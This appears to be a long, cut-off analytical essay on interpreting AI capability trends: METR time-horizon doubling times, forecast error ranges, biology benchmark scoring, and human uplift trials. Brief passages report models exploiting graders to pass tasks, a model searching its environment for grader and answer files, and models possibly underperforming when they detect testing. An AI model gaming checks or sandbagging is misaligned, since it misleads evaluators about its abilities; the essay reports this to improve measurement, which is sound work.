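METR's January table gives three doubling times for the same measure, one for each start date. The last column of the table below extends each trend line for three years.

| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 0.56 | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 0.84 | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.24 | 5,300-fold |

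Two forecasters using the same measurements can get three-year forecasts that differ by a factor of about 110 just by choosing different start dates. The 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would grow 48-fold, to about six working weeks, in one forecast and 5,300-fold, to about 14 working years, in the other.

There are good reasons to choose either a long or a short window. A long window has more points and averages over several changes in how companies build models, so one lucky release matters less. But if the growth rate rose in 2024, the older points make the estimate too low. A short window reflects such a change sooner, but it has fewer points and makes it more tempting to pick the start date that gives the preferred answer. A forecaster should give a reason for the start date that doesn't depend on the resulting slope, and show the results for other start dates.

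The choice of tasks can also change the forecast. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which would give about 1,070-fold growth over three years instead of 5,300-fold. The new tasks made the trend line steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the new set better overall but believes its tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

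Even with the tasks and start date fixed, the slope remains uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time on the line since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 110-fold and 1,200-fold growth over three years.

The three lines can be tested against newer models. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year and, after ten doublings, about 1,000-fold in three years. The seven-month doubling time from the full series now looks much too slow, but a three-year forecast based on January's 88.6-day estimate would have to be cut to about a fifth.

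### Looking for a ceiling

A set of tasks can't measure the full ability of a model that can easily do nearly all of them. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. None takes longer than 30 hours. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even this enlarged set nearly saturated.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit soon afterwards. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five tasks in the set take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this task set. An estimate in that range can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because the logistic curve has almost no data from tasks that long.

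Near a ceiling, technical choices that used to be harmless start to change the results. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.1 orders of magnitude, and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

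Other defensible choices have larger effects. The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out publicly available tasks, although METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. It falls to 9 hours if METR counts every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The horizon shortens in this second case because a few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve may overestimate the model's success on very long tasks.

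Human completion times also add noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, so correcting for the noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of that correction.

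Each of these changes shifts a single horizon by less than the start date shifts a three-year forecast, but they still matter when the trend line covers a short period. For example, a line drawn from the first point to the last over two years might give a doubling time of 88.6 days. If the last point's true value is 40% lower than measured, the doubling time is really 97 days, and the growth forecast for the next three years should be less than half as large.

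A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it instead of doing the work. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model could do without cheating. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored these runs, and METR said the figures were not robust. If a chart shows only one of these estimates, readers can't see that it depends on a judgement about what counts as completing the task.

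*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the November update. According to Faisal, it added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones and found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The human times in the new set are mostly estimates. If they are about as accurate as METR's earlier estimates, a task labelled as 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. The new line therefore extends further than the old one, but the evidence for its upper end is weaker than the evidence for the middle of the old line.

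### How wrong an extension could be

A trend line fitted to past data usually comes with an error range for its slope. That range is too narrow for a forecast because it doesn't account for future deviations from the line. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond developed a fuller way to estimate forecast errors in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical data on 53 technologies.

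In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a cost or of some other measure changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so a bad year isn't made good later, and next year's change starts from wherever the last one ended. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is:

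$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

*K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is K²/*m*. The forecast repeats the error every year for *τ* years, so the error's contribution to the variance grows with the square of *τ*.

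Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the forecaster has five past changes, and the forecast is for three years ahead. The variance is 0.09 × (3 + 9/5), or 0.432, so the standard deviation is 0.66 orders of magnitude. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which is 1.29 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. If the central forecast is 1,000-fold growth, the range runs from about 50-fold to 20,000-fold.

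| Years ahead | 95% range with five past changes | 95% range with twenty past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 4.4 either way | Factor of 4.0 either way |
| 3 | Factor of 19 either way | Factor of 12 either way |
| 5 | Factor of 72 either way | Factor of 30 either way |

A longer history helps, especially when forecasting distant dates, but it can't remove the uncertainty from future shocks. Even if the drift were known exactly, the range three years out would still extend by a factor of about 10 in either direction.

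These ranges treat *K* as known. A forecaster who has only five changes must also estimate *K* from them, and so few changes can easily make the trend look steadier than it is. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails for small samples. For five changes that value is 2.78, which widens the three-year range from a factor of about 20 to about 67.

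The 0.3 is only for illustration. For METR's series, a forecaster must estimate *K* from the yearly changes in the leading horizon, which include measurement error as well as real shocks. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to be related, and their full model allows for this. When one good year makes another more likely, forecast errors grow faster than the simple formula predicts.

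### When the growth rate changes

The formula assumes random shocks around a constant drift, so a lasting change in the drift can produce errors well outside the range.

Extrapolation was too cautious for the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of computer intrusion. The institute later shortened its December 2025 estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and in May 2026 it reported models above both trend lines. Over two years, an eight-month doubling time gives 8-fold growth and a 4.7-month one gives 34-fold. Anyone who planned defences around the original central estimate would have greatly underestimated the growth, although the institute had said that eight months was an upper bound. Points above a line can come from a single jump or from a lasting increase in the growth rate, and results from later models are needed to tell the two apart.

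The main reason to expect the trend to steepen is that AI now helps to build AI. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from the use of AI, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the growth rate rises, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale will underestimate progress. Naam cites a contrary analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, continued acceleration depends partly on how long companies can keep increasing their spending.

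METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The capability index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent period look fast by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

Progress could fall below the trend line because money, chips or data are limited, or because companies have used up a gain they can make only once. For example, a new training method may improve models quickly while a company moves computing power to it from older methods. Once most of that power has moved, further progress depends on growth in the total. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.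 Some quantities also have a fixed limit. The value of the simulated thefts, which doubled every 1.3 months, can't exceed the money held in the contracts.

A slowdown is hard to predict from past data. METR found in its original paper that an exponential curve fitted its results much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no evidence of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would put the estimated final level almost anywhere. The good fit is therefore a reason to expect exponential growth in the near future, but not for any particular number of years.

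A forecaster can at least show how a break in the trend would change the forecast. At the growth rate METR found since 2019, time horizons would grow 48-fold in three years. If the growth rate doubled after the first year, they would grow about 620-fold, and if it halved, about 13-fold. Readers would learn more from seeing those two numbers beside the central forecast than from a narrow error range around a single line.

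## Checking what a benchmark score measures

Every point on a trend line comes from a test, and for claims about biology, that test is usually written. The most cited is the Virology Capabilities Test, which supplies the evidence for the AI Frontiers claim about orders of magnitude. Before treating such a score as a sign of danger, a reader should find out who wrote the questions, how answers are scored, what help the human experts had, whether the answers could have leaked into a model's training data, and how much higher scores can go.

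### Who wrote the questions and how they earn credit

SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety developed the test with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers, many of the 322 questions came from practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search. Many questions include an image. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, so the test measures ordinary virology skills that someone planning misuse would also need.

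The people who build a test often also interpret its results. The AI Frontiers commentary discloses that one of its writers advised on two of the other tests it cites. This overlap matters less for the scores, which other groups can check by rerunning the tests, than for the conclusions drawn from them.

Each question lists four to ten statements. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, a model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Blind guessing almost never works, because even six statements allow 64 possible selections.

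The rule also makes moderate differences look large. Suppose every question has six statements, and a person judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right about 22% of the time, which is the experts' average. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 55% judges just over 90% of the statements correctly. The scores therefore don't mean that virologists know only a fifth of their field or that the model knows 2.5 times as much as they do.

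### What "above expert level" means

About three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test, answering questions in their own specialties that they had not written or reviewed. They could use the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Matching questions to specialties makes the comparison fairer, because a model would beat a specialist on the whole of virology through breadth alone.

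In April 2025, GPT-4o outscored 53% of these virologists, o1 outscored 89% and o3 outscored 95%. With three dozen virologists, each one accounts for almost three percentage points, so the gap between o1 and o3 is about two people. Their individual scores are also imprecise. For someone who would get 22% of all such questions right but answers only 20 of them, the standard error is about nine percentage points.

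A percentile also stops rising once a model has outscored every expert in the comparison. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did this in April 2026 with a score of 52.0%, and SecureBio had seen only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, do the same. Hindustan Times makes a stronger comparison, saying the latest models' scores of 55% to 61% are on a par with those of teams of top virologists. "Above expert level" can therefore mean above the average expert, above 95% of experts, above all of them or level with a team, and anyone who uses the phrase should specify which.

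The experts' working conditions matter as much as their number. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes these conditions in unusual detail for a set of computer-based biology tasks. Its experts had a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The researchers forbade AI assistance and checked for it by using screenshots and comparing submissions with AI answers.

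Between nine and 13 people completed each task. On one, writing code for a laboratory robot, nine experts averaged 20%, and every model tested beat the median expert. But some of the experts' mistakes on these tasks were programming errors, so part of the models' lead may come from better programming. The experts also earned the same flat fee for a hurried answer as for a careful one. Their scores are therefore good evidence of what a hired expert produces in an afternoon, but weaker evidence of what a determined expert could do in a month.

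None of these experts is the right baseline for a claim about novices, whose own scores without AI could be far below 22%.

### What the virology test leaves untested

The scores are fairly strong evidence that the best models are better than a specialist working alone with the internet at choosing the right answer from a list when a laboratory problem is clearly described in writing.

However, the test involves no hands-on laboratory work. Ho and Berg distinguish the physical part of tacit knowledge from the parts that written questions can test. They think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of the physical part, because virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses don't treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles. They also point out that existing evaluations barely address access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

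The questions are also separate from one another, while a real project can run for months, and an early mistake may go unnoticed until a lot of later work depends on it. The question writer has already noticed that something went wrong and decided which details matter, which a novice may be unable to do. This may partly explain why novices using models score far below the models alone.

SecureBio's own specialists looked for such limits by talking to the models at length. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, but the experts still had to contribute because the model's judgement and perspective were limited.

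### How other biology tests compare

Ho and Berg charted eleven tests, ten in biology and one in chemistry, taking many of the scores from Justen's 2025 comparison. In early 2023, models scored below the human experts on most of the tests. By June 2025, models had clearly passed the experts on most and were approaching perfect scores.

Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative than the two other tests that AI companies reported most often. One of those, LAB-Bench, includes a section called ProtocolQA, whose makers planted errors in published protocols for the model to find, but a misuser could look up the correct version. The other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), resembles a science quiz, possibly because its makers designed it to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

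The table below compares seven tests. The WMDP scores come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench scores from AI Frontiers, and the other model scores from SecureBio.

| Test | What it involves | Expert reference | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Textbook-style multiple choice | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini) |
| ProtocolQA | Finding planted errors in protocols | 79% | 78% (o3) |
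| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting common protocols | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22% | 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting routine laboratory work | 33% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting work with high-concern pathogens | 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| World-Class Biology | Free-text answers on rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

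The first three model scores are from 2025, so they are of little use for judging current models. The expert references also differ. The figure is slightly above the median expert on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, and slightly above the mean on World-Class Biology.

The size of a model's lead depends heavily on what the benchmark's makers set out to test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost five times the expert reference on World-Class Biology, but that test covers knowledge only a handful of specialists have, so a typical PhD biologist was bound to do badly. The result does help answer the objection that models led on the virology test only because they are good at multiple choice. If that were true, they should have lost much of their lead on World-Class Biology, where they had to write the answers themselves, and they did not.

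Descriptions of these results sometimes claim more than the tests show. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concludes that leading models are approaching and sometimes exceeding experts in "practical biological laboratory tasks", but the scores it cites as evidence are for answers to written questions.

### Leaks, refusals and changes to the test

If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Public tests are the most exposed. Writing questions whose answers are not online reduces the risk. Comparing scores on public questions with scores on similar questions that the makers have kept private helps check for the problem.

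A model that can search its environment may look for the answers during the test. Reflection AI read the records of a design task and found that its model, Beam, had searched for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. Several other models had speculated about how the grading worked. The searches found nothing useful, but Reflection AI could not have learned that from the scores alone.

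Refusals, by contrast, can lower a score. On the virology test, Reflection AI counted any answer that didn't match the key as wrong, including a refusal. A model that knows 60% of the answers but refuses half of the questions would then score about 30%, roughly level with the experts on the pathogen test. Leaving refusals out can also make a score misleading. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest, but those few may not have been typical. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so the model's scores are closer to what it can do than to what an ordinary customer would get.

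The software that marks the answers can also fail. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their replies, and the marking program treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking. Without that correction, the affected models would have looked less capable for a reason unrelated to biology.

Scores reported under the same test name can come from different sets of questions. The July 2026 version of the virology test has 279 questions instead of 322, and Reflection AI used only the 107 that need no image. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on those 107, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full earlier version. GPT-5.5 also had to answer the questions with images, so these scores don't show that open-weight models have overtaken the best closed ones.

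The 55% to 61% reported in the Hindustan Times in May 2026 needs the same caution. Only weeks earlier, SecureBio had described 52.0% as higher than the score of any leading model it had tested. A different subset of questions or extra tools could explain the gap, so a trend line that mixed the two sets of results would show several points of progress that may not have happened.

The differences can be much larger in computer security. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists two results for CyberGym, a test that uses known software flaws. The best score on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using its own software around the model. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, so some of the fourfold difference is real progress, but nobody can tell how much from these two scores.

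### How faulty questions bend a trend

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects correct solutions. A few such questions have little effect on scores when models fail most of the test, but the effect grows as models improve.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and correct answers to 20 of them are marked wrong. A model that knows 70% of the material scores 56, and its successor, which knows 95%, scores 76. On the 80 questions that are marked correctly, mistakes fall from 24 to four, a sixfold improvement. Judged by the scores alone, failures fall from 44 to 24, an improvement of only about 1.8 times. Later models will score just below 80, so scores will level off even if the models keep improving.

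Questions that accept wrong answers also make progress look smaller. If 20 questions gave credit for any answer, the same two models would score 76 and 96. Either fault makes a real gain of 25 points appear as a gain of 20.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can also distort the trend. If the makers of the first test corrected the 20 wrong answers in its key between the two releases, the newer model would score 95, and the trend line would show a jump of 39 points. Anyone who cites a plateau or a jump should therefore check whether the questions and their official answers are sound and whether they stayed the same. A model that gives the official answer to questions where that answer is wrong has probably had access to the answer key.

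### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. The best models outscore the experts on the virology test, but the test is not saturated because those models still miss more than a third of the questions.

According to Ho and Berg, a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little biological risk, but a model that does well may or may not add much. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give a novice serious help. Suppose also that 95% of models that could give such help would pass the test, along with 60% of models that couldn't. If the model fails, the chance of serious help drops to about 3%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%. Once nearly every new model passes, whether dangerous or not, a pass hardly changes the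 estimate.

Once models pass a test that experts fail, the test can no longer rule out danger, but the result doesn't show that the models are dangerous. Anthropic faced this situation in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, but also that the existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop these weapons. Both judgements can be right, because a precaution needs less evidence than a claim that the danger has grown by a stated factor.

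Anterola and colleagues found the same gap when they looked for a common danger threshold for AI companies. Models had saturated one set of long-form questions about biological threats and scored well above experts on the virology test, but their measured help with the whole process was low and uneven. In Anthropic's trials, experts who used Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of experts without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Evaluators judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although it scored higher on the virology test, about 42% against 38%.

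The apparent dip is weak evidence because the trials were small, the published ratios have no confidence intervals, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model may do worse when it detects that it is being tested. The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is no better supported, so it doesn't establish a trend.

A fixed maximum score can make a danger threshold impossible to reach. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4 at five times the average score of people with only the internet. That average was 25%, so the threshold was 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100%, and if they couldn't, no model could have reached the threshold.

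### From a score to a factor of ten

Even a sound score doesn't convert directly into a cost. Suppose a project requires solving ten problems like those in the virology test, and that the scores are success rates, so an expert solves each problem 22% of the time and a model 55%. If failed attempts are obvious and can be repeated, the expert needs an average of 4.5 attempts per problem and the model 1.8. The model then makes the project 2.5 times cheaper, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

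Now suppose a single wrong answer ruins the whole project. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.22¹⁰ for the expert and 0.55¹⁰ for the model, which is about 9,500 times higher. The same two scores are consistent with both "hardly cheaper" and "thousands of times cheaper". The difference comes entirely from an assumption about how real projects fail, which the virology test doesn't measure.

### When a benchmark is enough

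Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. Benchmarks are also faster than laboratory trials. In the six months Active Site took to publish its laboratory trial, four new leading models with better biological abilities came out.

A quick test can also lead to a fix before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says its testers received the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused one of the hazardous tasks. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused it every time. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump.

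Benchmark scores are sufficient evidence for some decisions. They can show which of two models is better at a written task, if both took the same version under the same conditions. A company can also use them to decide when to pay for a slower and more realistic trial. A low score can support the conclusion that a model adds little risk, but only if the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. On a simulated attack on a company network, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off, so a failure at 10 million tokens would have been very weak evidence that a model adds little risk.

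Benchmark scores are most informative when the test is nearly the same as the real task. In the simulated network attack, a model has to complete all 32 steps without help. No model released before 2026 did so, but GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues say that biology has no equivalent test. They also want testers to fix the number of attempts, the token budget and the surrounding software in advance and to publish the confidence interval with the score, because even for the network attack, two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

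## Reading trials of people working with and without AI

A benchmark measures how well a model performs, but a person using the model may get much less out of it. To measure what people gain from AI, researchers let some participants use it, give others only the internet, and compare the results. Few such trials test dangerous skills. The main results of those that do range from slightly fewer successes with AI to more than four times the odds of success, and much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in how researchers counted success.

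### How to read a trial

A good trial assigns people to groups at random. If participants chose for themselves, the most technically able might pick AI, and their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the model. The comparison group also needs the tools people would otherwise use, or the measured benefit of AI will include help that a search engine could have given. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the model alone on the task. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the AI users contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

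Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results. A trial with several tasks, milestones and ways of counting dropouts allows dozens of comparisons, and a few will probably look impressive by chance.

The usual summary is the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 10 is one order of magnitude. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 without it. The risk ratio is 2, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 4. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.6 to 2.5. The interval contains, roughly, the true ratios that fit the data, so readers can check a claim of a tenfold effect by seeing whether 10 is inside it.

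When the interval includes 1, researchers usually report "no significant difference", which is easy to misread as "no difference". Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, say fivefold, and test whether the data exclude it. They should also recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

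Risk ratios can mislead when the baseline is very high or very low. If 55% of people succeed without AI, even a perfect assistant can't produce a ratio above about 1.8. A tenfold effect is possible only when at most one person in ten succeeds unaided. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that AI has created a new capability. In a small trial that sign may be false, because even if none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could be about one in four.

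### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site ran the largest trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so not all were new to the subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

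The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory. They could not ask anyone for help.

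The trial had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The researchers lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus after the trial, but before they learned who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group.

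Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, this is very weak evidence that AI made people worse. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

The results for single tasks lean the other way. According to Active Site's own summary, the AI group did better at four of the five:

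| Task | Success with AI | Success with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the group without AI. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment.

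Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people are counted at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

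The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a model that assumes AI's effects on them are related. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it depends on the tasks being alike, and the researchers chose the method after seeing the low completion rates. Readers can reasonably conclude that AI probably helped a little.

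### Checking for a tenfold effect

If AI had made the participants ten times as likely to complete the core tasks, about 51 of the 77 people with AI (66%) would have completed them, but four did. If "tenfold" instead means a tenfold increase in the odds of success, the expected number is about 32, which is still far more than four.

The 6.6% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only five successes. But even if the true rate without AI were only 2%, a tenfold effect would mean about 15 successes with AI, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be less than one in 4,000. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold effect for those novices, using those models for those eight weeks. It also rules out the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying size, but not a doubling.

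If every scheduled hour is counted, the same numbers give roughly 3,000 hours of work per success in the AI group and 2,400 in the internet group. The interval for the risk ratio implies that AI could have cut the hours per success by a factor of up to 2.6 or raised them by a factor of up to about four. The largest saving in that range is about 0.4 orders of magnitude, while "ten times cheaper" requires 1.0. These figures exclude the cost of the laboratory, the materials and the use of the models.

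### Much larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4, or half an order of magnitude.

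On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. Part of that 5.4-fold gain comes from the test's all-or-nothing scoring. If each question had six independent statements, the scores would correspond to getting 61% of single statements right without AI and 81% with it. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the whole-question scores show a gain approaching an order of magnitude.

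The study is weaker than its narrow interval suggests. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed rather than random order. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. The gain disappeared on a long virology design task, where participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search for it. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result hard to interpret.

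Novices with AI mostly did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25% and the models 49%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42% and 61%. The virology comparison is less clear, because the models tested alone were newer than those the novices used. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test posted online in full, so this result is poor evidence that novices improve on what the models can do alone.

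Other trials also had people write something that experts or software then graded. In one, the UK AI Security Institute found an odds ratio of 4.7 for virus-recovery protocols, close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues. According to the institute, it scored AI-generated protocols against a rubric, then checked selected ones in a laboratory to see whether the rubric's scores could be trusted. Transformer described the work more broadly, reporting that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory.

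Amazon ran the largest study of this type. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports results from 527 non-experts who wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some had an unreleased model, some had only ordinary internet search, and others planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it the next. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The study found a material gain for radiological plans but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a retest no longer found the gain.

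A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that corrections of this type can hide real risks. A threshold in points can also miss a large relative increase. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise in the estimated chance of success from 1% to 9% would be ninefold and still fall short. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from having a second day. The biology result is therefore decent evidence against a big improvement in written plans, but it can't rule out a large relative increase in a small chance of success.

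AI companies have published their own trials in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. Anthropic's ratios of 1.82 and 1.97 for experts come from such trials. These ratios compare average scores, so a ratio near 2 doesn't mean that twice as many people succeeded. In Anthropic's trial with PhD-level experts, none of the AI-assisted protocols would have worked, despite their better scores. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier company trials often had only eight to ten participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that some also lacked control groups.

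### Smaller and different trials

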